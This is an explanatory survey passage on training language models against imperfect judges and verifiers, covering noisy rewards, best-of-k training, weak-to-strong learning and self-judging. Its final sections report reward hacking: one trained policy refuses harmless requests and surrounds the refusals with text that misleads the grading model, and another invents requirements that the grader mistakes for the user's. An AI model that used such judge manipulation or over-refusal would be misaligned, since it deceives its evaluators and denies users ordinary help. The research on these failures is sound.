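Part of the disagreement comes from two ideas that sound alike. One is that training makes the policy's most probable answers even more probable, which researchers call *sharpening*. The other is that training makes correct answers more probable, including ones that were rare. Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, the right one 30% of the time and another wrong one 10% of the time. Sharpening might raise each probability to the fourth power and rescale them, which reduces the right answer from 30% to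 6%. Training that multiplies the odds of right answers by twenty increases it to 90%. Sharpening doesn't require a judge, and it helps only where the policy's most probable answer is usually right.

In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) compared the two by running the same reinforcement learning program with different rewards. One version rewarded correct answers, and another rewarded answers that were probable under the base policy. They also tried sharpening at the time of use, without training. On easier mathematics, sharpening sometimes came close to training on correctness. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training for probability peaked at 63.5% on MATH-500, compared with 66.8% for training on correctness. With further training, its score fell to 19.6%, because the most probable texts tend to be short. On harder competition problems, with a stronger model,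 training on correctness was consistently better, and sharpening at the time of use was worse than ordinary sampling.

This is good evidence that the reward adds something beyond confidence. It doesn't show that training adds new answers, because Mittal and colleagues did not compare training with best-of-n, which also uses the reward. The reward was an exact check of the final answer, so a judge that makes mistakes might add less.

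In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked at which parts of an answer training changes. On 120 competition problems, training raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain.

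The base model could therefore do most of the reasoning but rarely made a few important choices. This result can be used to argue for either selection or training, because the base model could make each of those choices, but its chance of making all of them in one answer may be tiny.

For a developer, the useful question is how rare the good answers are. If the base policy is right with probability $p$ on a prompt and the trained policy is right with probability $a$, a perfect picker needs

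$$n = \frac{\log(1-a)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples to match one trained answer. With $a = 90\%$, that is about 7 samples when $p$ is 30% and about 2,300 when $p$ is 0.1%. The base policy can produce the answer in both cases, but only the first is a realistic alternative to training. A real judge makes the second case worse, since it has to find two or three good answers among thousands without choosing a bad one that it overrates.

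### Picking from a trained policy

A developer who has trained a policy can still draw several answers from it and have a judge pick one. Evidence that this helps is mixed. In *WebGPT*, picking from the trained policy was hardly better than picking from the base policy. In Bhatnagar's study, picking from 16 images raised the trained policy's accuracy from 68.0% to 77.8%.

The difference may arise because *WebGPT* used the same reward model for training and picking, while Bhatnagar's picker was not used in training. After training, the *WebGPT* policy's answers already score well with its judge, and the remaining mistakes are ones that judge tends to miss. Bhatnagar's separate picker could catch errors that the training reward missed. This is only a guess, since the two studies differ in many other ways, but a hospital with two good judges should probably train with one and pick with the other.

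One judge can still help in both roles if something more reliable checks its uncertain verdicts. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with AI agents that improve machine-learning programs, where testing one idea can take a full training run. They trained a judge to predict from a description whether an idea would help. When the judge chose which of 16 ideas to test, the average result rose from 38.8 to 41.5 with the same number of tests. They also used the judge's confident predictions as rewards for training the model that proposes ideas, and ran real tests only when the judge was uncertain, which allowed 2.75 times as many updates for the same number of tests.

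Training also makes a policy's answers more alike, which leaves the picker less to choose from. By one measure, 32 images of the same prompt amounted to 4.3 clearly different images for Bhatnagar's base policy and 3.1 for the trained one. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, found the same problem in programming. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using the share of tests that a program passes as the reward:

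| Policy | CodeContests, 1 try | CodeContests, 128 tries | LiveCodeBench, 1 try | LiveCodeBench, 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21.1% | 54.1% | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| Trained | 25.7% | 51.6% | 26.8% | 49.3% |

Training clearly helps a developer who will use one answer, but a developer who plans to draw 128 programs and run the tests on all of them would do slightly better with the base policy. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) cites other work that links such drops in performance to a collapse in diversity.

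Zhang and colleagues' method, which takes only a few tokens from the trained model, kept more of this variety. With 256 tries, it solved 67.5% of the competition problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. With one try, their scores were close. But the method has to run both models for every token, so the researchers recommend it only as a diagnostic tool.

### Training for the best of k answers

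Ordinary training maximizes the average score of one answer. If the hospital is going to pick from several, it makes more sense to maximize the expected score of the best one:

$$\text{max@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(r(x,y_1),\dots,r(x,y_k)\big)\big]$$

Maximizing the average score and maximizing the best score among several samples can favor different policies. Suppose one policy always writes summaries that score 6, and another writes summaries that score 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 6 compared with 5. But the best of four summaries from the second scores 9.4 on average, because all four score 0 only one time in sixteen.

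Bagirov and colleagues show how to train for this goal by changing the scores before an ordinary update. The program draws $n$ answers and considers every group of $k$ of them. Each answer's new score is the sum of the best scores in all the groups that contain it, divided by the total number of groups:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| = k}\ \max_{j \in S}\, r_j$$

For four summaries and $k = 2$, there are six possible pairs. The summary with a score of 5 is in three of them, whose best scores are 5, 5 and 8, so its new score is 18/6, or 3.

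| Score | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the mean | −2.75 | −0.75 | +0.25 | +3.25 |
| New score for $k = 2$ | 2.83 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Difference from the new mean | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.17 | +0.83 |

Ordinary training would make the summary with a score of 5 more probable, but the new scores make it less probable because a decent summary adds little when a better one is available. The worst summary is also penalized no more than the second-worst, so training discourages risky attempts less. The program sorts the scores and counts the groups with a formula instead of listing them all. Bagirov and colleagues also extend the method to training that reuses answers from a slightly older version of the policy. They report gains of up to 3.7 percentage points in max@k over other training methods.

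This calculation requires at least $k$ answers per prompt, which becomes expensive if the developer plans to pick from a hundred. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, estimate the best of many answers from a few. They assume that the highest scores follow the upper end of a bell curve, so the expected best of $N$ answers is approximately

$$\mu_{\text{top}} + c_N\,\sigma_{\text{top}}$$

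where $\mu_{\text{top}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{top}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the top-scoring fraction of answers, and $c_N$ is a constant that grows slowly with $N$. On instruction-following tasks, policies trained this way consistently did better than GRPO when a reward model picked from many answers.

Both methods give the most weight to the highest scores, where a poor judge makes its worst mistakes. This does little harm if a thorough set of tests determines which program is best. But if the judge sometimes gives a 10 to a summary that invents a diagnosis, training the policy to maximize the best score among many answers teaches it to produce such summaries occasionally, and the same judge will then pick them.

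## When the trained policy becomes better than its judge

It is easy to assume that a policy trained on a judge's scores can never be better than the judge. But "better than the judge" can mean three different things, and the evidence differs for each:

- The policy writes better answers than the judge would write.
- One answer from the policy is better than the judge's pick from several answers by the base policy.
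- The policy is right where the judge's verdict is wrong. For example, the hospital's judge rejects a correct but unusual dose, and the policy writes it anyway.

Policies often write better than their judges. A reward model can't write at all, so any policy trained on its scores writes better. One exception is the judge for Olmo 3. With its reasoning mode on, it stayed nine points ahead of the student it had helped to train. A trained policy can also do better than the judge's pick from several outputs. In Bhatnagar's image experiment, the policy trained on an object detector's scores did better than the detector's pick from 16 images. In *WebGPT*, however, using the judge to pick outputs did better than training against it.

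It is much harder to show that a policy is right where its judge is wrong. This takes an evaluator more reliable than the judge, and even then a policy that has learned to deceive evaluators can seem to have improved.

### Why a judge's errors can cancel out

Take again the judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and suppose its errors are random. A policy that is right with probability $p$ then has an expected reward of

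$$0.8\,p + 0.3\,(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.5\,p$$

This is highest at $p = 1$. The judge still rejects a fifth of a perfect policy's answers, but no other policy scores higher, so training on these scores pushes the policy towards always being right.

Suppose the hospital trains in rounds. In each round the policy writes new summaries, the judge accepts or rejects them, and the policy learns to reproduce the accepted ones. If copying is perfect, each round multiplies the odds that a summary is right by $0.8/0.3$, or 8/3. A policy that starts at 50% reaches 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. Selecting summaries from the unchanged base policy, with one verdict per summary, can't get past 72.7%.

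This gain requires the judge to make new errors in each round, so that it might reject a summary today and accept the same one tomorrow. With such a judge, the hospital could get the same gain through selection, by having the judge check each summary three separate times and returning only those that pass every time.

If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, neither method gets this gain. The second round accepts the same answers as the first, so accuracy on that prompt stays at 73%. Judging the answers again only repeats the verdicts. A judge this consistent is the more realistic case, because a reward model always returns the same score for the same text.

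Repeated errors can still cancel out across prompts if they follow no pattern that the policy can learn. Suppose the judge always makes the same mistakes about doses in the training letters, but nothing in a letter predicts whether the judge will be wrong. The policy may memorize some of these mistakes. But on a new letter, the correct dose earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.3, so the best general rule is to copy the dose correctly. If the judge's mistakes all concern insulin, the policy can learn to get insulin doses wrong.

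Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the random case for GRPO. The result depends on $J$, the rate at which the judge accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero. If it is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Errors therefore affect the speed of learning but not the final result, as long as $J$ stays positive and the policy sometimes gives a right answer.

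For the judge in the example, $J$ is 0.5. When half of the policy's answers are right, the difference in advantage is about 1.0 with this judge and 2.0 with a perfect one. At 90% accuracy, the differences are about 1.2 and 3.3. The last few errors therefore take longer to remove with this judge. In the theory, reducing a small remaining error rate by a factor of 100 takes about 100 times as many updates with this judge, but only ten times as many with a perfect one.

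Rad and colleagues confirmed the change of direction at $J = 0$ by training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python under artificial noise. But the theory treats all wrong answers alike, whereas a judge may reject most of them and still accept one kind every time. As the policy produces more answers of that kind, $J$ falls.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random errors in the reward reduce a trained policy's performance. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, using the share of tests a program passed as the reward. In some runs, they randomly reversed the test results for a whole group of answers, drawing new reversals each time a problem came up. With a 20% chance of reversal, the final policy scored within one point of a policy trained on correct results, although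 the 95% interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

Reversing a whole group does limited damage because it only changes the sign of every advantage. At a 20% rate, 80% of the updates point the right way and 20% the opposite way, so the average update keeps the right direction at 60% of its normal size. Reversing the results of individual answers seemed to do more harm. At a rate of only 10%, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. The true tests graded the final programs, so these runs are direct evidence that a policy can be right where the verdicts it trained on were wrong.

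Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. Before training, the policy scored 0.487. Training against a judge with four billion parameters, half the policy's size, raised this to 0.704, and training against one with 30 billion raised it to 0.871. A smaller judge can therefore improve a larger policy through its scores alone. However, the policy was trained only once against each judge, and the judges could read the tests, which made their task much easier than grading an essay. Some of the gain may also have come from formatting, because the score included a penalty for programs outside a marked code block.

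Real test suites repeat their errors, since a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained one copy of a small model on the usual three or so tests per problem and another on about a hundred extra tests per problem. While the first copy trained, close to half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests contained real bugs. Yet after 400 steps, the two copies' pass rates on new problems differed by only 0.20 percentage points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the programs Zhang examined from the largest group of errors were all different. This fits the idea that scattered errors do little harm even when they repeat. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model or one trained for longer might learn a pattern in the errors.

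Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately added patterns to the errors. Their models added and subtracted decimal numbers, and a program checked the answers with one of several built-in faults:

| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
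| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Wrongly rejecting one format did little lasting harm, because the policy could switch to another format and still give the right answer. Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer passed under the nearly-right rule, so the policy gained little reward by improving. The words "Certainly" and "Python" had different effects because of the habits that came with them. A policy that starts with "Certainly" can still calculate correctly, but the policy trained to mention Python wrote imitation code and made up the code's output.

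The judge's overall error rate didn't predict these results. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first, and one pattern of errors led to collapse while another with a strictly higher error rate only stopped progress early. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, concludes that most of the apparent contradictions in their results disappear once random errors are separated from errors that follow the model's own mistakes. The hospital should therefore look at which summaries its judge gets wrong, not just how many.

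### What the student learns from the judge

Cancelling out errors is useful, but many developers also hope that the judge's knowledge will pass to the policy. Yue and Vance tested this in 814 training runs. The students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had to answer a short factual question or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. In each run, they trained the student with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, then tested it on about 750 new ones.

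The graders included an answer key, five open judges of about the students' size, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose errors the researchers chose. At its default setting, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained students' answers, many of them wrong, and students trained with it learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore also tested stricter versions of the judges, which accepted only 50% or 35% of the answers.

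Learning a judge's errors on individual questions hardly helps a student get wrong answers accepted on new ones. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, which shows that the student had memorized what this judge would accept. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The same effect appeared with an artificial grader that accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83 to 85% of its students' wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35 to 36% on new questions, no more than chance.

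Correct verdicts on single questions didn't spread either. Yue and Vance compared each trained student with the untrained student following a simple rule. The untrained student sampled 32 answers to each question and gave the most common one, but said "I don't know" on the questions where its answers agreed least, as often as the trained student did. On a scale from 0 to 100, students trained on the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Students trained against Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and students trained against a small judge that could see the correct answers scored 1.0 points above it, but neither of these two differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

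Training corrected some answers to new questions but made almost as many correct answers wrong. Students also changed some answers when their grader had no outside knowledge. After subtracting this effect, the knowledge of the better graders accounted for 0.4 to 1.2 corrected answers per hundred questions.

These students were therefore better than single answers from the base model but not clearly better than a vote among 32 of them. Still, getting the same quality from one answer saves computation. Yue and Vance say there were no further gains because rewards can only reinforce answers the student already gives, and the grader isn't available when a new question arrives.

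### How a few verdicts can spread to a whole category

The judge's errors about a whole category spread much further. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. The PopQA training questions, which cover well-known people, places and works, included twelve others about capitals of former states, which Llama also answered correctly. The strictest version of the Qwen judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals, although none of those questions had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day states.

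The judge usually gave these answers a high probability of being correct. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% probability as the capital of the Roman Republic. But the strict version accepted only answers rated above 98%, so it rejected this one.

To check that the twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance set them by hand and left the others unchanged. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. With a stricter grader, rejecting four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

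The table shows results for Llama on PopQA. True reward counts every right answer as 100 and every "I don't know" as 50.

| Grader used in training | True reward on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, shown the correct answers | 85.9 | 0% |
| Llama's own majority vote | 82.9 | 11% |
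| Qwen judge, default setting | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepts half of the answers | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepts 35% of the answers | 69.0 | 98% |

The students also refused questions whose answers their judges would accept. Depending on the judge, Llama refused 62 to 95% of such questions about the capitals of former states. Training against a judge that only gave lower scores to a category made the student refuse most questions in it. Llama could still produce the answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

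A vote among five judges didn't prevent this, since the judges tended to reject the same right answers. Average accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem either. Students trained on the judges' rejections refused about as many known answers overall as students trained on random rejections, but more of their refusals fell in the categories that the judges rated low. Developers can check for this before training by having the judge score answers that the base policy gives consistently and counting the rejections in each category.

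### How well the student's own vote works

If a policy gains so little from its judge's knowledge, it may not need a knowledgeable judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the reference. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

This did about as well as the real answer key. Across six combinations of student and dataset, the average true reward on new questions was 0.2 points lower, with a 95% interval from 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where the vote did 3.4 points worse because the student often repeated the same wrong answer. Requiring 27 matching answers instead of 20 fixed this, but choosing that threshold requires some labelled questions.

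Better graders still helped somewhat. On average, models trained with Sonnet as the grader scored 2.0 points higher than those trained on their own vote, and those trained with a judge that could see the correct answers scored 3.1 points higher. But when the answer key itself was the grader, it rejected 37 to 39% of the right answers on one dataset. After training on those grades, Llama refused 70% of new questions and scored lower than before.

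These results suggest that scores are a poor way to pass on a judge's factual knowledge. Suppose the hospital's judge recognizes a dangerous interaction between two rare drugs. Training might teach the policy to warn about that pair if it appears in the training letters, and perhaps to write more warnings in general. It probably won't teach the policy about another pair that never came up in training. To catch those interactions, the hospital should keep using the judge to check new summaries, or train the policy on text that contains the facts.

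The student can still learn general habits from the judge. One of the judges favored longer answers, and the Llama model trained on its scores began to answer one set of questions in full sentences. It then correctly answered a third of the questions in that set that it used to get wrong. Plesner's policy also improved on new programming problems, where the same habits help repeatedly. "List every drug" is a rule of this kind, so a judge could well teach it.

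Yue and Vance studied only short factual answers, and a strong KL penalty kept the students close to where they started. They also looked for the same spread of refusals on a task about which requests to refuse, but the judges' rejections didn't concentrate in categories, so the test was inconclusive. It is still unknown whether a judge's bias about a category spreads in the same way when a policy writes long text.

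### Stronger students with weaker helpers

Several studies in 2026 used a small model to improve a larger one. The larger model improved in each study, but the small model often did something other than score answers.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to critique a large model's answers, which the large model then revises. The method keeps a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. The large model is then trained to write, without a critique, what it would have written with one. The small model doesn't need to produce the correct answer itself, since a comment such as "check the second condition" can be enough.

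With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, this training raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. On graduate-level science questions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic rose from 38.2% to 42.7%. However, the 42.7% was the best score from ten checkpoints on only 121 questions, and by the last checkpoint the model had fallen to 39.3%.

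The critiques may also help less than they appear to. Before any training, Jin and colleagues tested the large model on IFEval with up to sixteen attempts per question. At least one attempt succeeded on 77.8% of questions without critiques and 90.8% with them. When the researchers deliberately reused the most misleading critiques, the figure was still 88.0%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having the model revise its answer at all. Testing revision without any critique would have settled the question.

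Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, instead transferred what a small model had gained from reinforcement learning. They compared the small model before and after that training:

$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

This difference is positive for text that training made more likely. If training reached its optimum, the formula from the section on training shows that $\Delta$ equals the original reward divided by $\beta$, minus a constant for each prompt. Together, the two small models can therefore score answers without a separate judge. Suppose training raised the small model's probability of checking a result from 1% to 4%. The large model then receives a reward of $\log 4$, or about 1.4, for checking, even if it is better at mathematics than the small one.

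The small teacher solved 51.3% of the problems in the 2024 AIME competition, while a student with seven billion parameters started at 56.7%. Imitating the teacher directly lowered the student's score to about 50%, but learning from the difference instead raised it to 63.1%. The transfer took about four hours on eight A100 chips. Training the small model with reinforcement learning first takes far longer, about 160 hours on 32 chips in one comparison, but that was half the time needed to train the larger model the same way.

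*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) used the same difference more cautiously. The large model was trained with ordinary GRPO on correct answers, but the part of each update that lay along the direction in which training had moved the small model was made 50% larger. Whether the large model moved with or against that direction still depended on the correct answers. On four mathematics benchmarks, a student with eight billion parameters rose from 26.0% to an average of 51.9%, while GRPO alone and direct imitation of the teacher each reached 39.4%. These figures are averages of scores taken at five points during training, so they reflect how fast the model learned as well as how good it was at the end.

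| Small helper | Larger student | Test | Helper's own score | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, 3.8 billion parameters | 14 billion | IFEval | – | 61.6% | 68.7% |
| Trained teacher, 1.5 billion | 7 billion | AIME 2024 | 51.3% | 56.7% | 63.1% |
| Trained teacher, 1.5 billion | 4 billion | AIME 2024 | 51.3% | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Trained teacher, 4 billion | 8 billion | Four mathematics benchmarks | 38.7% | 26.0% | 51.9% |

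These results show that a student can write better answers than its helper and keep improving after that. They don't show that a weak judge's scores are enough, because Jin and colleagues used correct answers to filter the critiques, and the small teachers had learned from correct answers before they taught. Feng and colleagues' method also seems hard to tune for a new setting. When Park, Bae and colleagues tried it on three tasks, it averaged 37.8%, compared with 45.4% for ordinary GRPO.

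### A model as its own judge

A developer with no better judge can ask the policy to grade its own answers. This helps only if the policy judges answers better than it writes them. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested this method on logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. They had a Gemma 3 model write several solutions to each puzzle and judge each solution several times. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the solutions it had accepted to those it had rejected.

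In a second version, the model revised solutions that it had judged wrong, and the training pairs consisted of a rejected solution and its accepted revision. The table compares both versions with one round of training on correct labels:

| Model size | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
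| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model gained almost nothing. Its best result across four settings was 8.4%, and the other three settings made it worse. When it revised its work, it often turned right solutions into wrong ones. The largest model did nearly as well with its own verdicts as with correct labels. Size probably matters because the larger model was better at judging the puzzles and using its own feedback. The gains were much smaller on open-ended mathematics problems, where a flawed solution can look convincing. After training on these, the four-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 rose only from 75.8% to 77.4%.

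Repeating the process helped less each time. The four-billion-parameter model reached 44.1% after three rounds, while the same approach with a final round using correct labels reached about 53%. The model's accuracy on a single try improved, but its chance of at least one success in 32 tries hardly changed. Self-judging had mostly made the model more likely to produce good solutions it could already find.

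*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple account of why progress slows. In this account, the generation-verification gap drives improvement. If the model's single answers improve faster than the answers it picks from several candidates, each round narrows the gap, so the gains shrink exponentially and performance approaches a limit.

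Suppose the gap between single answers and picks starts at 10 points, and single answers improve three times as fast as picks. If training closes the gap completely, single answers gain 15 points and picks gain 5. A trained model can therefore become better than its own original picks, but only by a limited amount. Sun and colleagues found curves of this shape in several models, but they measured quality mainly by how confident a model was in its text, and a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

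Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a mathematics model for agreeing with the majority vote among its own 32 answers, and recalculated the vote after every update. Early in training, this worked about as well as using correct answers. On two of the three training sets, the best result matched training on correct answers, and accuracy on new problems roughly doubled. When they trained the model on the unlabelled test problems themselves, the majority vote among its answers also became more accurate, which is some evidence that training can beat selecting from the base policy's answers.

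Accuracy on the third and hardest set peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model ended up writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem, which earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers agree. Accuracy also collapsed in a longer run on one of the easier sets. The self-assigned reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so it gave no warning. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop.

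Yue and Vance used the student's own vote in 18 runs, and none collapsed. This is probably because they took the vote once, before training, and never updated it, so a policy that gave every question the same answer would match very few of the stored answers. Their runs were also short, and the KL penalty discouraged large changes. A fixed vote can never correct a training question on which most of the original answers made the same mistake. But for a developer without labels, it still seems a much safer starting point than a vote that changes with the policy.

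### When the judge is too small

The programming experiment by Plesner and colleagues shows that a judge half the policy's size can be useful. *TraceForge* (Wang, October 2026) had worse results. It trained one model to write reasoning in the style of the Qwen models and a second, the critic, to tell this text from genuine Qwen reasoning. The writer was meant to improve by trying to fool the critic.

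At first the critic was smaller than the writer. Within a few hundred steps it learned shortcuts for telling the two kinds of text apart. It did well on pairs it hadn't seen, but the writer could learn nothing useful from its verdicts. Wang then switched to a critic at least as large as the writer, and training worked.

This is a brief remark without measurements, and the critic judged whether reasoning looked genuine, not whether it was correct. It doesn't show that a small judge always fails. Plesner's judge had tests to check each program against, while Wang's critic only had to tell two sources of text apart, which it could do using any superficial difference. A hospital with a small judge should give it something concrete to check, such as the list of drugs in the original letter. The hospital should also try a short training run before a long one, because a high score on held-out examples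 didn't reveal the problem here.

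## When the trained policy exploits its judge

When a judge chooses among a base policy's answers, its rarest errors seldom occur, but a policy trained on the judge's scores can learn to exploit those errors every time.

### Why training finds errors that selection misses

Suppose one in a million of the base policy's summaries contains a strange phrase that makes the judge score it one point too high, and the judge scores all other summaries equally. If the judge picks from sixteen summaries, the one it picks will contain the phrase in about 0.0016% of requests. A hospital that summarizes fifty letters a day would see it about once every three and a half years.

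Training with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ has a very different optimum. It multiplies the odds of a summary with the phrase by

$$e^{1/0.05} = e^{20} \approx 485 \text{ million}$$

The odds that a summary contains the phrase rise from one in a million to 485 to one, so 99.8% of the summaries contain it. The judge would have to pick from about 693,000 summaries to reach even 50% by selection.

The penalty doesn't prevent this because it grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. Moving all the probability to summaries that were one in a million costs $\log 10^6$, or 13.8 nats. At $\beta = 0.05$ that is a penalty of 0.69 points, which is less than the point the phrase earns. In general, an answer with base probability $p$ takes over if the judge overrates it by more than about $\beta \log(1/p)$. A small change in $\beta$ can therefore make an enormous difference:

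| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Summaries with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Training may never reach this optimum, because a thousand updates with 512 answers each have only a 40% chance of producing the phrase even once. Once it appears, each update makes it more common, so later updates reinforce it more often. Training can look healthy for hundreds of steps before the phrase suddenly spreads, so a short trial run may not reveal the problem.

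Real exploits probably don't have to appear all at once. If half of a trick earns half a point, the policy can learn it in stages, each much more common than one in a million. Unlike selection, which starts afresh with each letter, training can also spread a trick between prompts, because the policy uses the same weights for all of them. If the phrase works on a letter about a heart patient, the policy may start to use it in every letter.

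### An experiment with judges of different sizes

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* shows how a trained policy exploits a judge that is a language model. The reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, graded answers to a wide range of instructions from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these grades, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to train them to match its grades.

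The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, with no KL penalty in the main runs. Throughout training, the training judge and the reference judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained against a judge that didn't reason ended up exploiting it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell sharply. Gao and colleagues had measured the same pattern for reward models. With larger judges, the reference scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but policies still exploited even the largest judge.

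Policies trained with reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters kept scoring higher with the reference judge. Their scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Each step used at least 1,024 answers, so each policy had generated more than 700,000 answers before its scores began to rise faster.

The Llama policy made its jump by misleading the judge, not by giving better answers. In the 100 examples the researchers inspected, it consistently refused harmless requests and surrounded the refusals with text that led the judge to treat them as correct. The prompt already told the judge to give very low scores to answers designed to manipulate it. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this policy's strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect the strategy.

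The same strategy worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers in pairs. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). By these scores, a small model that refused ordinary requests seemed to be one of the best creative writers available. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's technical prompts. The policies based on Qwen models did worse on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy, which the researchers attribute to differences between the base models.

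A second Llama policy, trained on a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. It too relied on misleading the judge. GPT-4.1 tended to treat requirements the policy had made up as the user's own, and marked the competing answer down for not meeting them.

### What changed the outcome

The researchers varied the judges to find out why reasoning made such a difference. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the reference judge on ordinary answers before any policy trained against that judge. A score of 100 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance.

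| Judge | Parameters | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 14 billion | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| No reasoning, with rubrics written by the reference judge | 14 billion | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| Reasoning, trained only to match the grades | 8 billion | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| Reasoning learned from the reference judge, about 43 tokens | 8 billion | 79.9 | Fall more severely than with 200 tokens |
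| Reasoning learned from the reference judge, about 200 tokens | 8 billion | 86.0 | Better than with 43 tokens, worse than with 980 |
| Reasoning learned from the reference judge, about 980 tokens | 8 billion | 89.3 | Keep rising |
| Reasoning learned from the reference judge, high effort | 4 billion | 85.9 | Keep rising |

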